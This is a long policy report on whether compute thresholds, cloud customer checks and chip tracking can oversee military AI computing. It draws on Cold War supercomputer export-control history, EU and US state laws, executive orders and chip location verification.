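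NUDT's next big machine, Tianhe-3, became known through scientific papers that researchers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for work on supercomputers. Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* gives an outside estimate of 1.7 exaflops at peak and 1.3 in sustained use. Dongarra told the South China Morning Post, for *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, that he had still received no benchmark result in 2022. Tianhe-3 also isn't on the list of 100 supercomputers that China itself publishes, and 72% of the systems on that list have no name, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*. The cost and power draw of Tianhe-3 don't appear to be public.

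Outsiders learned about some of Tianhe-3's uses before they had a reliable figure for its size. Civilian scientists wanted credit for their work and had to name the machine they used, which revealed its existence, but their papers covered only research they were free to publish. A military AI program would not be exposed in this way if its staff published nothing and its machine had no civilian users.

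China returned to the ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, a 42.2-megawatt machine in Shenzhen, which entered in first place. It uses Chinese processors, so the United States has fewer parts to withhold. Tom's Hardware says its developers reportedly used no public funding. Even so, they haven't named the chip's designer. Tianhe-3 would rank fourth if the outside estimate is right, but it was not in June's top ten, which the TOP500 (2026) reported in November had not changed.

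The ranking is a poor guide to AI clusters. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher quoted in the Express Tribune, thinks LineShine wouldn't be in the top five if the big cloud companies entered their systems. The ranking is also based on high-precision arithmetic, which AI training mostly doesn't use. LineShine came only fourth on the benchmark that uses lower-precision arithmetic, and at that speed it would need 146 days for 10^26 operations, about twice as long as El Capitan would.

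### A Cray for India

When a country buys a supercomputer from abroad, the seller's government can set conditions. The United States and Japan began to coordinate their export controls on supercomputers in 1984, and some of the first safeguards barred nationals of Soviet-bloc countries from using the machines. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985) records an August 1985 meeting where US officials discussed these safeguards. By then, Japan had denied about three dozen visa applications for this reason.

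India was the first non-Western country to get permission to buy such a computer. It wanted a machine from Cray, the leading American maker, to forecast the monsoon. US officials worried that India might use it to design nuclear weapons or let the Soviet Union study the technology. American negotiators asked to have Americans operate the machine and to be allowed surprise inspections. India objected that both would infringe its sovereignty, and by December 1986 the Americans had reportedly given way (The Christian Science Monitor, *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*). In October 1987 India settled for a $20 million single-processor model instead of the two-processor one it had asked for (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*).

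In practice the Americans kept close control of the Cray supercomputer at the weather center in New Delhi. ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby* describes high fences and armed guards around the center, and a machine room that only Cray employees and US citizens could enter. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the site stayed under direct US security until 1994.

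These restrictions stopped at least some military use. The Times of India reported in 1992 that the center had turned away engineers who wanted to run "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited the story as evidence that its safeguards worked, according to *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (Auerbach, 1993). But the story shows only that the staff stopped people who asked openly. They would have found it much harder to catch someone with access who hid a weapons calculation inside a scientific program.

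A second Cray sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, collapsed in December 1992 after US agencies argued about safeguards for two years. By then India had spent $10 million, the price of the second Cray, on developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which combined as many as 256 small, widely available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had given up on, though far slower than Cray's best.

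Gary Milhollin, who ran a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy had succeeded because India had to do the work itself, while Cray complained that Washington had created a competitor. The policy also left Washington unable to check how powerful India's computers were. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, noted in *Export Controls* (1998) that American officials had asked to test the Param's speed and India had refused. American officials could not confirm the announced speed of a Chinese machine called Galaxy either.

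The conditions in New Delhi were possible only because the buyer wanted something it could not yet make. An American or Chinese armed service that buys chips at home has no foreign seller whose conditions it must meet. An army that imports its chips might have to accept conditions, and such conditions are in use again. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that US licenses for some AI chips sold to China restrict resale and remote access by third parties.

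### Safeguard plans on paper and in practice

The US Commerce Department eventually drew up a standard contract for such sales. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, which dates from 2006 or later, barred buyers from using the computer to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them. It also banned any other national security work the exporting government had not authorized. The buyer could not resell or upgrade the machine without permission, or let anyone run programs on it from elsewhere.

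The buyer's own security staff had to monitor the computer around the clock, approve its users, inspect programs where necessary and remove any that broke the license conditions. They also had to keep usage logs for at least two years. US officials could visit at short notice to analyze the software and compare the logs with the permitted uses. This was an early form of workload verification, the term AI governance researchers now use for checking what kind of computation a cluster performs.

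American officials barely used these powers. When GAO asked in 1998, Commerce Department staff said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for monitoring the plans, even though it had a commercial interest in selling more machines to the same customer.

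Usage logs might work better for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. A scientific supercomputer runs many programs for many people, and a bomb calculation could pass for ordinary physics. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so an accurate log would show it. Inspectors would still need a way to tell whether anyone had falsified the log, since under these plans the buyer's own staff kept it.

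### A secret site in Israel

The closest precedent for military-owned AI computing may be a Cray supercomputer that Israel's defense ministry wanted for a secret military site. The machine was rated at 2,625 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the unit US export rules then used. The intelligence services intended to use it to make and break codes. The Pentagon provided funding for the purchase, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

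A group of experts from five US agencies rejected the sale in October 1995. They worried that Israel might use the Cray computer to design nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, and nobody could check because the site was closed to Americans.

Soon afterwards the government raised its definition of a supercomputer to 7,000 MTOPS. Machines below that speed no longer needed a security plan, a requirement the site could not meet, so the government approved the sale. The site was still closed to officials, and they had learned nothing new about it. Commerce never had to find out whether a security plan could work inside a secret military building.

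Even a close ally with American funding refused access, and the United States dropped the matter. That is a discouraging precedent for attaching inspection rights to AI chips for friendly armed forces. The security plan did delay the sale, though, which suggests that an exporter has most of its influence before it ships the hardware.

### How supercomputers reached Russian weapons laboratories

The rules that took effect in January 1996 left much of the checking to exporters. For countries such as Russia and China, an exporter could sell a civilian customer a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. For a military or weapons-related customer, it needed a license from 2,000 MTOPS upward. The exporter had to decide which kind of customer it was selling to.

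In September 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sent four computers worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main laboratories for designing nuclear warheads. It had no license, according to the Arms Control Association. The company said it hadn't known that the laboratory was a nuclear site, but the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* points out that a 1995 Commerce Department guide had listed the laboratory's product line as the "development of nuclear weapons".

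An IBM machine also went to Russia, apparently to the other laboratory, Arzamas-16. Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy, announced these purchases to the press in January 1997. Washington had been refusing to license supercomputers for the same laboratories, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*, but Russia obtained these machines without licenses.

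GAO counted 17 computers that had gone illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid $8.5 million, the maximum fine. Silicon Graphics later paid $1 million in criminal penalties and $182,000 to settle related charges, FreightWaves reported in *California Shipper Fined $1 Million for Illegal Computer Exports*. The $182,000 settlement also covered illegal exports to Israel, China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

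The fines were much larger than Silicon Graphics' sale, but the laboratories already had their computers. A customer check for AI chips or cloud services could fail in the same way if it depends on a seller recognizing a military buyer. Chelyabinsk-70 was among the easier buyers to recognize because it was a famous laboratory on a published list. GAO found that companies often lacked the information to tell military from civilian customers in China, where only the government might have it.

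### The 1998 law and what its visits could prove

Congress responded with new rules, which took effect in February 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia. The government had ten days to object. Commerce also had to visit every such machine after delivery.

Agencies caught more through the notices than through the visits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that they reviewed 938 proposed sales in the first 13 months. They let 828 go ahead and required license applications for 101, mostly because they suspected a military or weapons connection. Nine of these buyers had previously received American computers without a license.

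Of the 390 computers exported in fiscal 1998 that required a visit, Commerce had completed checks on 104, or 27%. All 104 were favorable, meaning that someone had seen the machine and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms. Another check, still incomplete, found that two computers might have gone to a military user. Nearly two-thirds of the unvisited machines were for China, which had allowed no visits before June 1998. Commerce thought it futile to ask about machines sold before then.

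A visit could prove that a computer was where the exporter had said it would be, which ruled out physical diversion up to that day. It could not establish what the computer was used for. Officials from the US weapons laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide this, and the visitors had no computer training. An expert could learn more from the machine's internal data, but this examination would be expensive and intrusive.

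*Export Controls* (GAO, 2004) examined visits for all kinds of sensitive exports and found similar weaknesses. Commerce had checked about 6% of the licenses it approved for countries of concern from 2000 to 2002. It gave 62 favorable ratings, more than one in six of the total, even though no agent had seen the item. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of the conditions they were supposed to follow. Commerce officials said that no completed enforcement case had started with a visit.

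The agents were more confident about computers than about most other goods. About two-thirds of those who answered GAO's survey found it easy to judge whether the owner of a digital computer was following the license conditions. The laboratory officials are probably better judges, since they run weapons programs and know how someone might disguise one.

Britain, France and Germany, all close allies, also kept American inspectors out, but did the checks themselves and passed on the results. China later accepted visits but set the procedure and, according to the Commerce Department, limited the number each year. Most of the buyers visited had declared themselves civilian. Armed forces would have much stronger reasons to refuse inspection, and inspectors have had to negotiate access to nuclear and chemical sites under separate treaties.

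Counting hardware may be more useful for AI than it was for supercomputers. A single computer in the 1990s could significantly help a weapons program, so how it was used mattered more than where it was. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so an inspector who counted the chips in a military building could work out the maximum amount of training possible there without seeing the software.

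### Why the MTOPS threshold kept rising

The MTOPS rating measured the theoretical speed of one computer. An exporter could calculate it before shipping a machine, and a customs officer didn't need to understand the buyer's work to use it. But ordinary computers kept getting faster. The table compares the government's limits with the speed of common machines. The last three limits applied to sales to civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia.

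| Limit or machine | MTOPS |
|---|---|
| US definition of a supercomputer until September 1993 | 195 |
| Pentium II personal computer, 1998 | 408 |
| Limit from January 1996 | 7,000 |
| New desktop computers, 2004 | 6,000–12,000 |
| Limit from January 2001 | 85,000 |
| Limit from January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 to 2002, the speed above which a computer needed an export license doubled about every 15 months. Without those increases, many desktop computers on sale in 2004 would have needed a license, based on the speeds listed in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

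Buyers could also link small machines together, as India had done with the Param. Eighteen of the 1998 personal computers had a combined rating above the 1996 limit, though each was far below it. Linking them efficiently took skill and didn't suit every calculation. Still, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the system had become ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop countries from linking uncontrolled ones. In later testimony, GAO called MTOPS "outdated and invalid" for deciding which computers needed a license.

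Some increases in the export limit had commercial as well as technological causes. American companies wanted to sell more computers, and the Clinton administration wanted to help exporters. Its 1996 decision to raise the limit relied heavily on a Stanford University study that described machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS as too widespread to control. In 1998, GAO objected that the study had no data to support this. Its own inquiry suggested that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above even 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for a more thorough analysis after the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

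No single limit on computer speed could have matched the danger, because a computer's value depended on what its owner already knew. A Department of Energy study found that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers. Faster machines would have helped China most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, because it already had some test data to put into its simulations. Russia needed them less because it had so much testing experience.

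In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with Weighted TeraFLOPS, which also measured speed. Today's compute thresholds count total operations instead. Dividing a run among many machines doesn't reduce that total, so these thresholds avoid the loophole that undermined MTOPS. But they share its other problem, because a given run needs a smaller cluster as chips get faster. Technical progress in the 1990s only pushed the limit up, whereas better algorithms are also a reason to lower AI thresholds.

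An official could calculate a computer's MTOPS rating from its specifications, without the buyer's help. The newer thresholds, which count the total computation in a training run, can't be checked this way. That total appears only in the plans and logs of whoever runs the chips, and on a military site the armed forces control those records.

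## Do compute thresholds and customer checks bind a military operator?

No compute threshold now in law appears to oblige an armed force to report a training run on its own machines. European lawmakers explicitly excluded defense. American state laws have much the same effect because they apply to private developers, and the states could not easily have regulated the military directly. It is less clear whether a company that trains a model for a military has obligations, though in California it may have duties on paper. Customer checks cover even less military computing, because the versions the US government has proposed concern foreign customers.

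### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce any serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

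A government body can be a provider, since the act's definition includes any "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model and places it on the market. But Article 2(3) excludes most military work. It exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry, a contractor or any other type of entity.

The word "exclusively" limits this exemption. According to the act's introductory recitals, a system built for an army comes under the act if someone later uses it for civilian, humanitarian or police work. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes comes under the act from the start. A company that offers one model to both the public and an army must still meet its duties under the act for that model.

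Article 2(3) may also have a drafting gap. It excludes AI "systems", but the 10^25 threshold applies to "models". Under the act, a model is the trained component and a system is the product built around it, so the exclusion, read literally, leaves military models inside the law.

This probably makes no difference to a ministry, because the duties begin only when a provider places a model on the market, and a ministry that trains one for its own staff isn't selling it. France's armed forces could train a model of any size on Asgard, their classified supercomputer, without telling the Commission. The literal reading could matter to a contractor that delivers a model for payment, because it looks more like a seller. But the contractor would have a good defense, because the same paragraph leaves member states' national security powers untouched, again regardless of the type of entity they entrust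 with the work. The Commission gained its power to fine model providers only in August 2026, and nobody seems to have tested the point.

Even without the exclusion, an army that adapted an existing model would probably have no obligations. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

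South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations but exempts AI that is solely for defense or national security.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention contains no compute threshold, but unlike the threshold laws, it puts its main duties on governments. States that join must apply it to the activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf", a description that fits defense contractors.

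But Article 3(4) places matters of national defense outside the convention. A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, including those of its intelligence agencies, on the understanding that they respect international law and its own democratic institutions. That understanding carries no reporting duty, so outsiders learn nothing from it about an agency's computing.

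### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the same developer. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

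A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The duty to send these summaries would be the most useful one for military computing, since an armed force might never release its models. But it could hardly apply to an armed force, which has a budget rather than revenue in the ordinary sense.

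The Pentagon probably does not count as a "person". American courts generally presume that the word excludes the government unless the legislature indicates otherwise, and the US Supreme Court applied that presumption to a federal agency, the Postal Service, in 2019. California's law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so even a developer that the law clearly covers need not assess what the armed forces might lawfully do with its model.

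New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties for developers above the same revenue figure, including a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature first passed in June 2025 defined a person as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental group, which would have clearly excluded armed forces. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

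Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and covers large frontier developers. From 2028 they will need an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could in principle uncover a training run that a company had left out of its reports. But an auditor would need a security clearance to examine a classified run, and the federal government decides who gets one.

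### Why states can rarely regulate federal operations

A state legislature could not bind the armed forces just by naming them in its law, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819, when the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank, courts have held that a state may not tax or regulate the federal government directly unless Congress clearly agrees. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not require the driver of a government mail truck to have a state license.

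Congress sometimes agrees to make federal facilities follow state rules. In 1976 the Supreme Court decided that Army bases in Kentucky did not need the state's air pollution permits, although the Clean Air Act made federal facilities meet state standards. Congress changed the act the next year to require the permits, while letting the president exempt a facility where the country's paramount interest required it. Congress could do the same for compute reporting, but so far it has not.

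Contractors have weaker protection. A state can normally apply a general law to a private company that works for the government, even if this raises the government's costs, but it may not single out federal contractors. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for only workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation. A state also may not decide who is fit to do federal work. Arkansas lost a case in 1956 after trying to require a state license from a company building on an Air Force base.

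SB 53 is a general law, so the rule against singling out contractors probably doesn't prevent it from applying to them. But if SB 53 required a contractor to disclose classified information, federal secrecy law would prevail.

Some bases are also "federal enclaves", land that a state handed over to federal control. State laws passed after the handover usually don't apply there without permission from Congress. This could matter at Edwards in California, one of the five bases where the Air Force offered land for data centers in 2025. But SB 53 regulates developers rather than data centers, so a Californian company could not easily avoid the law by putting its chips on a base.

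### Contractors that train models for a military

Existing laws best cover the most common case, in which a large AI company trains a general model and then makes a modified version for classified networks. California counts the computing used in both stages together, so if the original took more than 10^26 operations, the modified version will have too. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before or when it supplies a "substantially modified" frontier model to a third party, such as the Pentagon. The company may redact the report to protect national security, but it must explain the redaction as far as security allows and keep the full text for five years. The public could therefore learn that a military version exists, though probably not much about it.

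Training at a government-owned laboratory is harder to classify. A private company, Lawrence Livermore National Security, runs the Livermore laboratory in California for the Department of Energy. If the company used the laboratory's El Capitan supercomputer for a training run of more than 10^26 operations, it would have trained a frontier model and, on a plain reading of the text, would be a frontier developer.

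SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, and it is unclear whether the company would be one. A court would have to decide whether federal money that covers the laboratory's costs counts as the company's revenue, and whether any of the company's owners, which include the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel, controls it closely enough to be an affiliate. The company could also argue that the Department of Energy was the real developer, since the department owned the machine, chose the project and would own the result.

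A contractor could avoid some of SB 53's duties more easily, because the law does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A clause forbidding the contractor to disclose the project would probably create such a conflict. The contractor would then have only the duties compatible with the contract, which the agency that wants the secrecy helps write. If the laboratory kept the model for its own use, it would also have no duty to publish a report on release.

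### The 2023 reporting duty and the 2026 executive order

A federal reporting duty would avoid the conflict between state and federal power, and the United States briefly had such a duty. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training or planning to train models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to report their training, security measures, who held the finished model and how it performed in safety tests.

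The order also required reports on computing clusters, including their location and total power, even if nobody had trained anything on them. The reporting threshold was a theoretical 10^20 operations per second in one data center with fast internal connections. A threshold based on speed would have suited military computing better than one based on training operations, because an owner knows the speed of its hardware before it starts any run. If the Pentagon split its AI Arsenal program equally among five sites, each would have about 34,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, on the middle cost estimate used earlier. Each site could then perform about 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which would have exceeded the threshold.

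The Pentagon would probably not have had to report its computing clusters. Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The act's definition of a "person" includes companies and state and local governments but does not mention federal agencies. A contractor that owned a cluster would have been covered as a company. It would have reported to a federal department that could handle secrets, which would have avoided one of the main difficulties with the state laws.

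The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Trump's own order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), replaced none of this. It does create a threshold, but bases it on a model's capabilities in cyberattack and cyberdefense. The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified testing process. The director of the NSA then decides, in consultation with other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models".

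Participation is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The order does not require the armed services to submit their own models, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The arrangement could therefore give the military a better view of private AI development without giving civilian regulators any new view of military development.

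### Strong models below the threshold

Even if every military exclusion were repealed, the duties that apply to individual frontier models would not cover strong models that stay below 10^26 operations, as most of Anthropic's did in 2026. Anthropic is still subject to the rules for developers if it has trained even one model above that threshold.

An armed force starting its own program might never cross the threshold. Suppose it needed 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model as good as it wanted. On the assumptions used earlier, that would take about 3,600 Rubin chips for 100 days. The chips would fill 50 racks and draw about 12.5 megawatts. If better methods then cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, an equally good model would take about 5.6 × 10^24 operations two years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

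Legislators can lower the threshold, as Anthropic has suggested, but the rules would then cover many more developers. A 100-day run of 10^25 operations needs only ten racks, which a university or a medium-sized company could own. El Capitan could do that much computing in a week. A weapons laboratory could fit the run between two ordinary jobs, and outside observers would probably not notice.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that public estimates of how much compute went into Claude models have typically been too high, even though Anthropic sells its models to the public, publishes research and has many customers who test its products. Outsiders would have far less information about a military model. A regulator that had to prove an armed force had passed a compute threshold could easily be wrong by enough to change the finding.

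A test of abilities, like the one in the June order, works better than a compute threshold as models come to need less compute, but an outside regulator could not run it on a military model without the operator's cooperation.

### What cloud providers could do

Customer checks might seem more promising, because they don't depend on the developer reporting itself. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a company that rents out computing:

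- Securing means protecting the data center and the models inside it from theft and sabotage.
- Record keeping means knowing who the customers are and how much compute each of them uses.
- Verifying means checking a customer's claims, for example that a job is not a large training run.
- Enforcing means limiting or ending service when a customer breaks the rules.

Each role requires more of the provider than the one before. Cloud companies already do much of the first two for their own reasons. Verification may require them to look more closely at a customer's work, and enforcement means losing a sale. Government involvement changes all four roles, mainly by changing who may receive the information.

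### American rules for foreign customers

The US government first took up customer checks in January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, because some had rented servers to hack American targets. President Biden's 2023 order extended the effort to AI training. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both orders.

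The proposal would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any deal in which a foreign person might train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and the part about AI training lost its main basis when Trump revoked Biden's order.

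Congress then took up chip rentals. American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but did not clearly stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country, such as Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licenses for such rentals. Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the bill in the debate, saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to CM Trade Law's *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access* (2026).

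The House bill's definition of remote access, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), excludes most military computing. The user must be a "foreign person", which excludes the American armed forces. The user must also reach the chips over a network from a different location, which excludes a foreign army using American chips inside its own base. Britain's defense ministry has a Google cloud that is cut off from the internet, so it would probably fall outside the bill even if Washington wanted to include an ally.

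Senator McCormick's office announced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025 (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The Senate had not voted on the bill by July 30, 2026, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law.

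Supporters have also tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House sponsor, Michael Lawler, offered its text as an amendment (Lawler, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). In July, a news report posted by Senator Banks's office (*Tech*, 2026) named three other chip bills that senators expected to include in their version, but not this one. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

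The Commerce Department went ahead without it in mid-November, when its export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule on remote access that took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their parent companies, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

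"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This rating multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so 750 of them reach the limit. At 40% utilization, those 750 chips would take slightly more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. Only 86 Rubin chips would reach the same limit, if each scores 140,000 based on its 8-bit speed.

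Like the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s, this limit depends only on the hardware's specifications. It improves on them by adding up all the chips that serve these customers, even across separate data centers if the operator has linked them. Moving chips to a prohibited use after the original sale also requires a license. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule is open for public comment until January 19, so the numbers could change.

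The rule may well have some effect on foreign armed forces. Chinese military bodies have obtained chips through companies and universities, and a Chinese company that rents computing abroad could also be doing military work. Data centers now have a reason to find out who owns their customers, although they do not have to find out what those customers are computing. The rule's test refers to "companies", so it does not clearly cover an army unit that rents in its own name, but other export controls already restrict supplies to Chinese military users.

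None of these measures requires a provider to report on the American armed forces. A legislature could extend customer checks to domestic customers, just as banks must identify all their customers. The more basic problem is that many military sites have no provider to carry out these checks.

### Customer checks in the four military arrangements

The table shows how a general duty on providers would work in each form of military computing if a government adopted the duty without a military exclusion.

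| Arrangement | Who could do the checking | Could it tell a civilian regulator? | Could it cut off service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's classified cloud | The cloud company | Not about classified work | Physically yes, but US policy opposes it |
| Private data center on base land | The tenant, if it runs the machines | Yes for commercial customers, no for classified ones | Depends on the lease and contracts |
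| Government-owned, contractor-run | The contractor, which is also the operator | Only with the agency's permission | Only by breaking its contract |
| Government-owned and government-run | Nobody outside the government | No provider exists | No provider exists |

The provider of a classified cloud could perform all four roles. It secures the site to a higher standard than an ordinary data center, bills the customer and can see how hard each machine is working. Some of its staff have the clearances to examine suspicious jobs. But it is a crime to give classified information to someone who isn't authorized to receive it, and the fact that an agency is training a certain model may be classified, so secrecy law can stop the provider from reporting what it knows. A law could get around this by naming a recipient that has the right clearances and is independent of the agency using the cloud.

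Enforcement would conflict with NSPM-11, a June 2026 White House memorandum that opposes letting suppliers disable the military's AI. Microsoft was able to cut off an Israeli military unit in 2025 partly because the unit used its commercial service. A company that did the same to the Pentagon would risk its other government contracts.

On base land, much depends on what the tenant rents out. If it sells computing by the hour, it is in the same position as any other cloud company. If it rents the military a hall with power and cooling for the military's own machines, it is closer to a landlord. It knows how many megawatts the hall draws, which sets a rough upper limit on the computing inside, but it has no usage logs to check. The same building could hold both kinds of customer. A regulator that received records for the commercial part could subtract that part's power use from the building's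 total and estimate the size of the military part, so an armed service might insist on keeping the total secret too.

A customer check is supposed to give a regulator a second source of information, independent of the operator. It would not do so at a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor. Many of the contractor's employees know what the machines are doing, but they are not independent of the operator, because running the machines is their job. The contractor probably keeps excellent records, but it keeps them for the agency that pays it.

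A defense ministry that runs its own data center could have its computing office check the units that use the machines, adapting Heim and colleagues' idea for companies with their own data centers. This might help the ministry control its own staff, and a legislature could ask to see the results. A foreign government or a civilian regulator would still be relying on the ministry's own account of itself.

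Chip suppliers sell chips to a government-run site rather than provide a continuing service, so they may know how many chips they delivered but don't normally see how the buyer uses them.

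## Can chip tracking follow chips into a military facility?

A regulator with access to suppliers' records could probably work out how many AI chips an armed force has received, but it could not tell where they went afterwards unless the force cooperated. Sales records end at delivery, and location checks need a network connection, which secret sites usually lack. A license built into the chip could work on an isolated network, but US policy opposes giving companies that kind of control over American military systems. The Chip Security Act, the US tracking bill closest to becoming law, covers only chips in other countries.

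### From the factory to the buyer

An AI chip passes through only a few companies on its way to a data center, and all of them keep records. A manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints dozens of processors on each silicon wafer and discards the ones that fail its tests. A packaging plant joins each good processor to stacks of fast memory. The designer, such as Nvidia, sells the finished chips to server makers, which build them into machines with serial numbers and sell those to data center owners, sometimes through distributors. A regulator with access to all these records could compare them at each stage, for example by checking the number of chips packaged against the amount of memory bought.

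Outsiders have to estimate output instead:

Chips made = wafers × processors per wafer × share that work

A wafer holds roughly 60 processors of the H100's size. Manufacturers treat the share of processors that work as a trade secret. If an analyst assumes 80% and the true share is 85%, the estimate of working processors will be about 6% too low even if the wafer count is right.

Accounting for chips requires nothing from a military site until they are delivered, and it works the same way whether or not the site is air-gapped. After delivery, only a physical count can show whether the chips are still there. An owner who refuses the count can move chips, resell them or report working ones as broken.

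The records can also list the wrong buyer. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made but not who they were for. A similar problem can arise without fraud when armed forces buy chips through contractors.

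### Timing a signed reply

Export officials have no reliable way to learn where chips are after a sale, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which considers timing checks the most promising solution. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how they work. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a digital signature that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close:

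Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a landmark receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 1,500 kilometers, in case the owner has a faster link. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret signing key and put it in a device near the landmark, which is difficult but may be possible for a state.

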